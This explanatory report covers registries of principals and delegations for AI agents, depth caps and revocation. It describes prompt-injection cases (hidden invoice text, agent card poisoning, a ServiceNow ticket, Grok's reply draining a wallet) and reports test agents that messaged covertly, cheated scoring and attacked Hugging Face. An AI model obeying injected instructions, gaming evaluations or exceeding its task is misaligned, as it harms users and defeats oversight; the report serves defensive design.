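# Registries of principals and delegations for AI agents, and caps on delegation depth

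## What are principals, agents and delegation?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as write. It opens files, queries databases, sends messages and runs other programs in pursuit of a goal that someone has set. Agents also hand work to one another. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, describes a common pattern in which one agent splits a task and passes the parts to specialised agents, which may call on further agents in turn. (Reece's text is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an adopted standard.)

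When a task passes through several agents, the system that receives the final request, such as a bank or a file store, deals only with the last agent. To decide whether to do what that agent asks, the system's operator needs to know whom the agent is working for and how much of that person's authority it has. A registry of principals and delegations records this information. A cap on delegation depth limits how many times agents may pass a task on.

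### Ana and her three agents

Ana works in finance at a company that lets her approve supplier payments of up to €5,000. She appoints a coordinator agent (many products call this an orchestrator) to deal with the month's invoices. The coordinator hands the checking to an invoice agent, which compares each invoice with the matching order. The invoice agent hands the scanned documents to a reader agent, which picks out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account.

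A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Ana is the principal of all three agents, including the reader, which she did not appoint and may not know about. Security engineers often use the word more loosely. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for swapping one digital credential for another, uses it for every party in a transaction, including a program that acts for somebody else. In that usage the coordinator is a principal too. Here the word has only the narrower sense.

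Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to carry it out. The scope of a delegation is the set of actions and resources it covers. Ana's delegation to the coordinator might cover payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers already on the company's books, until the end of the month. The coordinator might then let the invoice agent read invoices and purchase orders but pay nothing, and the invoice agent might let the reader open the files in a single folder. Each scope is smaller than the one before it, which engineers call narrowing, or attenuation. Nobody passes on more authority than they hold, and they usually pass on less.

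Scopes are harder to determine for agents than for ordinary software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, points out that clicking a button leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead have to infer the limits of its authority from a scanned invoice and a spoken command. If Ana says "sort out the March invoices", it isn't clear whether she has authorised the agent to pay them or only to check them.

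### Counting depth

The delegation chain lists, in order, the parties from the principal to the agent now acting. Here, the chain is Ana, the coordinator, the invoice agent and the reader agent. An agent's delegation depth is the number of agent-to-agent hand-offs in the chain leading to it. Ana appointed the coordinator herself, so it has depth 0. The invoice agent has depth 1 and the reader agent has depth 2. Depth doesn't depend on how many agents are working. If the coordinator took on ten invoice agents at once, all ten would have depth 1.

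Products start counting delegation depth at different points. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, puts the first session at 0, which matches the convention here. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the documentation of another agent program, does the same. In its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic counts layers of sub-agents (agents that received their task from another agent) below the main conversation, which gives the same numbers. But GDP Labs' *Delegation Chain*, a guide for agent developers, counts all the parties in a chain, including the user. A chain of user, orchestrator and worker has "depth 3" in that guide, while the worker has depth 1 here.

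The table shows the number that each convention would give to Ana's agents, and the default limit in each product.

| Product | Coordinator | Invoice agent | Reader agent | Default limit, in the product's own count | The same limit as a depth here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenClaw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP Labs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 for an agent, 5 for a chain | 1 for an agent, 3 for a chain |

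So a limit of 3 allows two more hand-offs in Claude Code than when it is set as GDP Labs' limit for a single agent. With default settings, Ana's reader agent could start work in Claude Code or OpenClaw, but Codex and the GDP Labs software would not create it. Anyone who compares caps across products, or copies one from a policy document into a configuration file, first has to check where the count starts.

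The top of the chain also needs checking. GDP Labs lets a chain begin with either a user or an API key, a secret string that a program presents to gain access to a service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards agency, explains that any person or program that gets hold of the key can use it. A chain that starts from a key may therefore list every agent correctly without identifying the principal.

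### Impersonation, delegation and plain requests

Ana can put the coordinator to work most quickly by giving it her own login. The payment system then attributes everything the coordinator does to Ana, and the logs show only Ana. This is called impersonation. As Jones and colleagues define it, a party that impersonates Ana is indistinguishable from her to anyone who receives its credential. The standard allows limits on what the impersonator may do and for how long, and even allows a credential that works only once. Even with such limits, the receiving system has no way to distinguish the coordinator from Ana.

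In the same standard, delegation means that the coordinator keeps its own identity and acts as Ana's representative. The log entry shows that the coordinator acted on behalf of Ana. If a payment turns out to be wrong, an auditor can tell whether Ana or the coordinator made it.

Impersonation is widespread nonetheless. South reported in October 2025 that people often can't tell agents' actions from their users' own, and argued that delegated authority should replace impersonation. NIST's specialists, writing after a round of public comments in 2026, still found that people commonly give agents their personal and company logins. They also warn about a less obvious version, in which someone runs an agent on their own computer under their own user account, so the agent has all of that person's access without anyone having decided to grant it. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier,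 credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

Giving an agent both a delegation and access to a person's login does not work well either. Suppose the coordinator has a proper delegation, limited to €5,000, and can also use a browser in which Ana is still logged in. Reece calls this second route ambient authority. Checking the delegation shows that it is valid, but not that the payment was made under it. The same problem undermines human approval. If company policy requires Ana to confirm a certain payment in person, and the agent operates under her login, no record can prove that she gave the confirmation. The controls in the rest of this subject therefore bind an agent only where it has no route other than the delegated one.

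Many messages between agents carry no authority. If the reader agent reports that an invoice is urgent and needs paying today, it is giving information and perhaps a suggestion, but it authorises nothing, because the reader never had the authority to order a payment. The same is true of a supplier's email that asks for quick payment. Anthropic's Claude Code puts a header on each report that a sub-agent returns as its result, stating that any instructions or claims of approval in the report are the sub-agent's own words and carry no authority from the user. A sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction of its task, though it still acts within its own permission settings. If the software has asked for the user's approval, no agent's message counts as that approval.

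### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who sent a message or request, and authorisation establishes whether that party may do what it asks to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and adds auditability, which means that everyone involved can check that nobody has altered the credentials or the claims in them.

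Either check can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose a stranger sends the coordinator a message in Ana's name, telling it to pay a bill of €3,000. Ana is entitled to approve that sum, but the message should fail on authentication because she didn't send it. Now suppose the invoice agent asks the payment system to pay the same bill and proves its identity. The request should fail on authorisation because the agent's scope covers only reading.

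When an agent acts for a principal, authentication and authorisation each have to cover both of them. South notes that a service has to authenticate the agent's software and the human user, and record that the user meant to delegate. For authorisation, Reece separates whether the agent may perform this kind of action at all from whether its principal is entitled to the particular resource involved. If an administrator carelessly set the coordinator's limit at €10,000, a payment of €6,000 would be within the agent's permissions even though Ana could not approve it herself. A system that meets Reece's proposed requirements would refuse the payment, because it has to pass both checks.

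South and colleagues call this arrangement authenticated delegation. It lets an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent files a patient's claim with an insurer's agent. If neither can verify the other, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, and the insurer's agent might reject genuine ones.

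The concepts are more settled than how to apply them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification, authentication and authorisation as separate problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the same US agency. In February 2026 they were asking the public for help with basic parts of each, including how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf. They limited the planned project to agents inside an organisation and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

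### The confused deputy

A request can pass checks on an agent's identity and permissions and still do harm if the agent uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. The firm had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost.

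Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy traces the underlying fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had one.

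The same thing can happen to Ana's agents. The invoice agent might serve several departments and so have permission to read all their files. If the coordinator asks it for the legal department's bills, which Ana has no right to see, and the system checks only the invoice agent's own permissions, the agent will fetch them. Reece warns against solving this by replacing the agent's rights with all of Ana's, because that creates an over-privileged deputy, and whoever gains control of it can do everything Ana can.

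Language models are easy to confuse in this way through prompt injection, in which someone puts text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text with no firm boundary between them, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the damage, since they may never be able to rule out the attack.

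A dishonest supplier could try this on Ana by hiding instructions in an invoice to make the reader agent report a different bank account. The reader's narrow scope gives some protection because it can't pay anyone, but it passes its report to the coordinator, which can make payments.

A registry lets whoever receives an agent's request find out whom the agent acts for, who gave it the task, what it may do and whether that permission still stands. The people responsible for a system set a depth cap to limit how many times agents can hand on a task.

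## What goes wrong when nobody tracks who an agent acts for?

Since October 2025, security researchers and journalists have documented several cases in which an agent used its authority for someone who had no right to it. Three of the five described here were demonstrations that harmed nobody. In one of the other two, an outsider took cryptocurrency worth more than $150,000, and in the other, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company's servers. The missing control varied from case to case. Most cases needed only one hand-off between agents, and one needed none.

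### A hired agent that gave orders

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built two agents for a demonstration in October 2025. One was a financial assistant that could view a user's investments and buy shares. The other was a research assistant, an independent service that the financial assistant could query for market news. They communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange messages.

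In one demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for AI market news, and the financial assistant passed the request to a research assistant. Before returning its summary, the research assistant sent back further requests, which led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had never asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news. In a companion demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions and obtained the user's earlier conversation and a description of the financial assistant's tools. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling and had not seen it used in a real attack.

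The user had given the financial assistant authority to trade. The research assistant received only a request for news and no authority to trade. Narrowing worked as intended but didn't help, because the instruction went back up the chain to the financial assistant, which already had the authority. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be the reader agent telling the coordinator to pay an extra bill.

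Checking the research assistant's identity wouldn't have helped either, since it was the agent that the financial assistant had contacted. But it had no right to ask for a trade, and the financial assistant needed a way to tell an answer to its question from an order.

Unit 42 thinks the most effective defence is to make the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. It also recommends signed agent cards, which are the descriptions that agents publish about themselves under A2A so that other agents can find them and decide what to ask of them. A signature makes it hard for one agent to pose as another, but does not protect against a trusted agent that someone has subverted.

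A signed agent card can still be unsafe to read. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious agent puts instructions into its own card. Another agent that reads the card while deciding whom to delegate to may follow those instructions. A registry built by copying in agents' descriptions of themselves would have the same problem.

### A ticket that borrowed an administrator's authority

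Unit 42 considers session smuggling less of a risk where one administrator controls all the agents, but a report on ServiceNow shows that agents inside a single company can also misuse authority. ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' internal requests, such as hardware orders and fault reports. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can find each other and share out work. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, found that someone with very few permissions could use a harmless agent to enlist a more powerful one.

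Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then filed a ticket from an ordinary account, which couldn't read other people's tickets, and planted instructions in the description. When the administrator asked the ticket agent to process it, the agent tried to follow the instructions but couldn't carry them out alone. The platform then found the records agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one the ordinary account owned.

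In other tests the agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Now Assist agents normally run with all the permissions of whoever started the interaction. The administrator wanted one ticket summarised, but both agents could do whatever their tools and the administrator's permissions allowed. The control failure here was passing on all of the administrator's authority, which makes this another confused deputy problem, like Hardy's compiler. If the ticket agent had held only the right to read that one ticket, and had been unable to pass on more than that, the records agent could not have opened the restricted ticket.

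These two agents could work together without anyone deciding that they should, because ServiceNow's software by default groups agents that a company publishes to the same chat service into one team and lets them discover each other. AppOmni found that users often don't realise this. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello was alarmed that it was intended, and told The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

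AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it also describes remedies that don't require buying a product. The attack works only if the agents can use their tools without a person's approval, so companies can require approval for the powerful ones. They can also split agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot reach one that changes records.

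### An email address in place of a login

In the ticket case, the person who started the agent was the administrator. Costello found another flaw in ServiceNow's software that let an outsider pass for the administrator. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. With only the email address of someone who had an account, the outsider could run AI agents with that person's permissions and bypass the company's login checks. In the demonstration, Costello had an agent create a new account with full administrator rights and then logged in to it.

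The flaw was in a channel that ServiceNow had added to let outside agents send requests to its own agents. The channel required a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same one to every customer, so it could not be used to verify who was calling. The software then accepted an email address alone as proof of which user was making the request.

The system here did not authenticate the sender. If Ana's company had the same flaw, anyone who knew her address could give her coordinator a task. The later checks would offer little protection, because the delegation chain would appear to start with Ana and each agent could stay within its scope while working for an impostor.

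AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) mentions no known case of anyone exploiting it.

Costello used an example agent that ServiceNow installed with the product. He found that an agent only had to be active to run outside testing, although people who worked with the software generally believed that someone first had to deploy it to a suitable channel. Attackers could therefore have access to a powerful agent that a company had never chosen to use. ServiceNow has removed that example. AppOmni advises companies to approve agents before use and to retire those that nobody needs, which they can only do if they keep a list of their agents.

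### A public reply that moved money

In May 2026 an attacker used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to take money through Bankrbot. Bankrbot is an AI agent that sends and trades cryptocurrency when X users ask it to in ordinary language. Bankr, the service behind it, automatically opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so it had opened one for Grok.

The attacker posted an encoded payment instruction, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was addressed to Bankrbot, which treated it as a command and sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values them at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The transfer appears on a public ledger, but CryptoSlate had to reconstruct the earlier steps from other people's posts because the attacker's original message was gone.

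A Bankr developer said 80% of the funds had come back, which leaves tokens worth about $31,000 to $40,000 at the prices of the day unrecovered. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records the harm as having occurred.

It is hard to say who Grok's principal was. According to the developer, whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and neither Bankr nor xAI, the company that makes Grok, controlled this wallet. But Grok's account posts answers to strangers' questions. Bankrbot had no record of whom Grok could spend money for, or of anyone authorising Grok to spend it. It relied on the account name, which was genuine. If Bankrbot had had a record of the principal and a rule that payments need that principal's authority, it could have refused because nobody had delegated spending to Grok.

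An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The rule was lost when the developers rewrote the agent, and they have since added a stronger block. Keeping such rules in a registry outside the agent would protect them from a rewrite, as long as the new version still consulted the registry. CryptoSlate similarly recommends that code outside the language model enforce limits on amounts and recipients.

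### Assignments among agents that should have been isolated

The largest case began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

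One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators estimate that these made up about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while the coordinator was active. The agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

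OpenAI had given the coordinator a test problem and no authority over any other agent, but other agents did what it asked. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken such requests as instructions. A researcher they spoke to pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents, which could explain why they complied, but the investigation did not cover this.

The agents also encountered impersonation on the board, and eventually devised a way to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature would let an agent check who had sent an assignment, but it could not make the assignment legitimate, because nobody on the board was entitled to give one.

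The agents got into private databases and code repositories at Hugging Face. OpenAI itself reported that the agents also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

For about a week OpenAI didn't know that the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face were its own. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 it found evidence that its own agents were involved (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had received an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network.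 The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, Axios reports.

This is the only one of the five cases in which tasks clearly passed through several agents with no limit on onward delegation. Poor delegation records don't fully explain what happened, though. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help their shared effort to cheat. A registry would not have changed that reasoning, although it might have helped OpenAI trace the activity sooner. The figures should also be treated with some caution, because the investigators relied on AI agents to search a very large set of records, caught those agents making errors, and expect that they missed others.

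### Which cases would a depth cap have stopped?

The table sorts the cases by the main control that was missing, though several lacked more than one. Grok, for instance, also really was the sender but had no right to make the request.

| Case | Main missing control | Outcome | Depth cap that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's share purchase | Check that a genuine sender has the right to ask | Demonstration | 0 |
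| AppOmni's support ticket | Narrowing: authority passed on whole | Demonstration | 0 |
| BodySnatcher | Authentication of the sender | Demonstration, flaw since fixed | None |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Record of the principal | Real loss, mostly recovered | 0, if Bankrbot counted Grok's reply as a hand-off |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Limit on onward delegation | Real intrusion | None that the agents could bypass |

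A cap of 0 means that an agent may not delegate. It would have prevented the hidden share purchase, but it would also have stopped the financial assistant from asking for the market news. Any higher cap, including Codex's default of 1, would have allowed the purchase, because the research assistant was only one hand-off from the user's own agent. Bankr's old rule against obeying Grok worked much like a cap of 0 for a single account, and it left the rest of the service usable.

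A depth cap of 1 would have let the support ticket attack through, whichever way we count depth. If the ticket agent recruited the records agent, they had depths 0 and 1. If we count the ServiceNow component that manages the agents and hands out their tasks as the coordinator, both agents had depth 1. With BodySnatcher, the attacker could give orders directly to an agent that appeared to be working for the administrator. That agent had depth 0, so there was no hand-off for a cap to block.

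These cases can't show how often long chains fail. A researcher who can demonstrate a flaw with two agents has little reason to build a chain of five, so published demonstrations will tend to involve short chains whether or not long ones are more dangerous.

The attack on Hugging Face did involve longer chains. A cap of 1 would in principle have stopped agents from passing on the coordinator's assignments, though it would still have allowed the hundreds that the coordinator sent directly. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents from each other, which is stricter than any depth cap. The agents handed out work through a software store that nobody had intended for messages, so a depth counter in OpenAI's official delegation software would not have counted those assignments.

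## What does a registry record, and who keeps it?

Like a depth counter, a registry covers only the agents and delegations that somebody has recorded. It needs two linked tables, one of agents and one of the delegations between them. Published designs differ in detail but have enough in common to fill in both tables for Ana.

### The agent table and the delegation table

The agent table has one row for each agent.

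| Identifier | Owner | Principal | Purpose | Public key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coordinator-01 | Finance systems team | Ana | Settle the March invoices | Key 1 | Active |
| invoice-01 | Accounts payable team | Ana | Compare invoices with orders | Key 2 | Active |
| reader-01 | Document team | Ana | Find the supplier, amount and bank account | Key 3 | Active |

The owner is the person or team that maintains the agent. If the reader starts misreading account numbers, the document team has to fix it, not Ana, the principal. The public key lets other systems check that a message came from the agent, which signs its messages with a matching secret key. Someone on the owner's team should write the purpose, to guard against attacks like the one on agent cards that Keysight described.

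ABT Labs, a little-known publisher of guidance on agent identity, describes a longer entry that also includes an accountable executive, a risk tier and a list of the systems the agent may use. The status must be active, suspended or decommissioned.

The delegation table has one row for each hand-over of a task.

| Delegation | Giver | Receiver | Scope | Expiry | Remaining hops | Parent delegation |
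|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Ana | coordinator-01 | Read invoices and orders; pay known suppliers up to €5,000 | March 31 | 2 | None |
| D2 | coordinator-01 | invoice-01 | Read invoices and orders | March 31 | 1 | D1 |
| D3 | invoice-01 | reader-01 | Open the files in one folder | March 10 | 0 | D2 |

Remaining hops are the further hand-offs that a delegation allows. The reader has none, so it can't pass its task on. The last column links the rows into a chain. An auditor who wants to know why the reader opened a file starts at D3, looks up its parent D2, then D1, and arrives at Ana. D1 includes the right to read invoices even if the coordinator never opens one, because the coordinator can't pass on a right it doesn't have.

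BIAN's *Create delegation chain entry* specifies a very similar record. The page is part of the technical reference for the Agent Governance Protocol from BIAN, a banking industry standards group. Its record also includes a spending limit, when the receiver accepted the delegation, and a set of signatures. Every row names the principal, so one search would find every delegation that rests on Ana's authority. A registry that follows the protocol rejects any new entry that breaks the scope or hop limits. It therefore enforces those limits as well as recording delegations, provided that other systems turn away agents whose delegations aren't in it.

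Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Delegation Chains*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, puts both kinds of information in one record. An agent's entry holds its permissions, its depth and its parent agent, and may also name a sponsor, an organisation and an expiry date. Developers can look up an agent by its identifier or find all agents with the same sponsor. One table is simpler than two, but each entry can list only one parent. If the invoice agent also worked for the legal department, it would need a second identity in the registry.

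The tutorial's example also has a gap at the top of the chain. It starts with a manager agent, so an auditor who traces a task back would find a responsible person or team only if somebody had filled in the optional sponsor field. The sample code for tracing a chain stops without an error when it can't find a parent's entry. If somebody deleted the coordinator's entry, the chain would appear to start with the invoice agent.

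*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) describes a registry that stores agents, their permissions, their delegation chains and any revocations. It requires every chain to start with a principal, which must be a person or organisation that others can verify. Agents have identifiers in a format that principals may not use, so a checker can reject a chain that starts with an agent. Like Reece's, this is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and not an adopted standard. It is due to expire on December 12, 2026.

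Some designs also record how well an agent has behaved. Singla includes a reputation built partly from signed endorsements. Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a trust score, which a sub-agent doesn't inherit from its parent. If it did, an attacker who took over one agent with a high score could create others that started with the same score.

### From registration to removal

An agent has an entry only if someone registers it, and people in a hurry will skip this step unless they need it. ABT Labs therefore proposes that unregistered agents get no credentials. This works for agents that need their own credentials, but not for agents that people run on their own computers under their own accounts. NIST warns that such local agents make a central repository of identities hard to maintain.

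Next, someone has to bind the agent to its principal. If the finance systems team could type "Ana" into the principal column, it could create an agent with her authority without her knowledge. In Singla's draft, the principal authorises the agent through a consent procedure, using software that holds the principal's secret key. The receiving side may also have to agree. In VERA, a scheme for withdrawing delegations, a delegation becomes valid only after the giver's organisation signs it and the receiver's organisation adds it to a signed list of accepted delegations.

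The agent then receives its credentials. NIST points out that many organisations run agents for only a short time but don't realise that the credentials should be equally short-lived. If the reader agent needs ten minutes, a token that lasts until March 31 gives a thief three weeks to use it. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that NIST and the US cybersecurity agency have published final recommendations on how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The recommendations cover tokens in general, including those for single sign-on.

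A change of owner and a change of principal need different treatment. If the finance systems team hands the coordinator to another team, the registry's administrator can update the owner and leave the delegations in place. The new team should replace the agent's secret key in case the old team kept a copy. If Ana moves to another job, D1 has to end, and her successor has to make a new delegation. Replacing Ana's name in the existing row would make it look as if the successor had authorised Ana's earlier payments.

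Suspension stops an agent while someone investigates, and the owner can reverse it. Removal is permanent, but the agent's row should stay in the registry because an auditor may need to look it up months after the agent last ran. In Microsoft's example, revoked agents remain in the registry with the status "revoked" and disappear only from the list of active agents.

Removing an agent from the registry's active list doesn't necessarily close its accounts in other systems. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of NIST's plans, lists the System for Cross-domain Identity Management among the standards NIST is considering. Companies already use it to create and delete employees' accounts in other systems automatically, and could do the same for agents.

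### Does every copy of an agent need an entry?

The coordinator might run ten copies of the reader on a pile of scans and shut them down an hour later. The registry could have a single entry for the reader as a type of agent, or a separate entry for each copy.

The people who write the standards haven't settled this question. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public what information an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or temporary. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two IETF working groups on the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan, a digital identity specialist, admits that people in the field haven't always been precise about that difference.

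With only one entry for the type, the company couldn't stop one copy without stopping all ten. If a copy had read a dishonest supplier's invoice and reported a false bank account, the company could tell from the log that a reader had done it, but not which one or what else that copy had read. Giving each copy its own entry solves both problems but makes the registry much larger. A company that ran as many agents as OpenAI did in its July test would add tens of thousands of entries in one exercise, nearly all for agents that would soon no longer exist.

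SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested to NIST that an agent's identity should persist and belong to an organisation, while its permissions should last only as long as a task. SpruceID also wants every agent that does work to have a unique identifier. Microsoft's toolkit creates a new identity with each delegation, which gives every copy its own entry but leaves no lasting record of the type of agent.

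Two tables allow a compromise. The agent table can have one row for the reader, listing its owner and purpose. The delegation table can have ten rows, one for each copy, listing the copy's identifier, its key and an expiry time an hour away. The company could then withdraw one copy's delegation, or stop all ten by marking the reader's row in the agent table "suspended".

In October 2026 NIST followed its questions with advice on designing the systems that manage agents' identities, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The advice is a post on the agency's blog and isn't binding.

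### Withdrawing one delegation when an agent has two

Suppose Ben, who works in purchasing, has a coordinator of his own that also uses the invoice agent. Ben delegates to his coordinator in D4, and his coordinator delegates to the invoice agent in D5. D2 and D5 let the invoice agent read the same invoices and orders. When Ana's work is finished, her coordinator withdraws D2, but the invoice agent should still be able to work for Ben.

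Microsoft's registry revokes agents, not delegations, and revoking an agent also revokes every agent below it. This makes sense after a credential theft, since nobody should trust an agent that the thief may have set up. In Ana's case it is too broad, because revoking the invoice agent would interrupt Ben's work.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose its authority only if every path from a principal to that agent used the withdrawn delegation. Their formula for the agents that lose authority is:

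T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the graph of all delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents with an unbroken path of valid delegations from a trusted starting point, such as Ana or Ben. The backslash means "without". To apply the formula, a program lists the agents that have authority before the withdrawal, lists them again afterwards, and revokes those missing from the second list.

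Before D2 is withdrawn, the list contains both coordinators, the invoice agent and the reader. All four stay on the list and keep their authority afterwards, because a path still runs from Ben through his coordinator to the invoice agent and on to the reader. Without Ben's delegations, the invoice agent and the reader would have dropped off the list.

The program also has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the company suspects the invoice agent and withdraws D2 and D5 at once. If the program checks each withdrawal separately, it finds the path through D5 when it checks D2, and the path through D2 when it checks D5, so combining the two results revokes nobody. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs and found that handling each withdrawal separately left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases.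 This matters most in an emergency, when a company is likely to withdraw several delegations at once.

Liu and colleagues compared VERA with two simpler methods. One revokes the receiver and everything below it. The other does the same but only within one organisation's systems, as happens when each organisation manages only its own agents. They built workflows in LangGraph, a toolkit for multi-agent programs, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals.

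| Method | Who loses authority when Ana's coordinator withdraws D2 | Correct results in the test |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | Nobody | 100% |
| Revoke everything below | Invoice agent and reader | 35.7% |
| Revoke everything below, within one organisation | Invoice agent, and the reader if the same organisation runs it | 49.0% |

VERA's perfect score shows only that the software follows the formula, not that the formula is the right policy, because Liu and colleagues used the same formula to decide which results were correct. The other methods' failures are more informative. The method that stopped at organisational boundaries failed in all 880 cases where a revocation should have crossed one. For example, if an outside scanning firm runs the reader, and the invoice agent's only authority comes from Ana, a revocation that stops at the company's own systems leaves the reader with access to her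 folder.

It is less certain how often companies share agents this way. Liu and colleagues designed the test workflows themselves, and 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent with more than one parent. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of those graphs contained such an agent. But the graphs show how the programs can pass control between agents, which they can do without delegating any authority. Only 18 of the graphs were free of loops and so suitable for the revocation test.

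VERA assumes that one valid path is enough. If company policy required both Ana and Ben to approve an agent's access, that access should end when either of them withdraws approval, and the program would need a different formula. The paths also have to grant the same permission. If Ben's delegation had covered only purchasing records, it would not justify letting the invoice agent keep reading Ana's records.

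The reader is a harder case because D3 names D2 as its parent, which means the invoice agent gave the reader its folder as part of Ana's work. Under VERA the reader keeps its authority because it can also trace a path to Ben. A stricter registry would end D3 along with D2 and require the invoice agent to issue a new delegation under D5. This would cause some interruption, but it would prevent anyone from continuing Ana's task on Ben's authority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tying authority to a particular path requires another formula.

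An outside service can use signed evidence from the organisations involved to check VERA's result without asking a central registry. The signed lists of accepted delegations stop anyone from making the invoice agent look cut off by leaving D5 out of the evidence. Liu and colleagues tried this 40 times, and their checking program rejected every attempt. The check doesn't protect against an organisation that signs contradictory evidence.

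### The delay before a withdrawal takes effect

Ana can withdraw a delegation in a second, but a payment system that checked the coordinator's permission earlier may have saved the answer. Until it checks again, it will go on accepting payments. Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations to other software, but suggest a way to budget for the delay. The number of actions that an agent can take on withdrawn authority is up to:

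v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate at which the agent acts, TTL is how long a system relies on a saved permission, and δ is how long news of the withdrawal takes to arrive.

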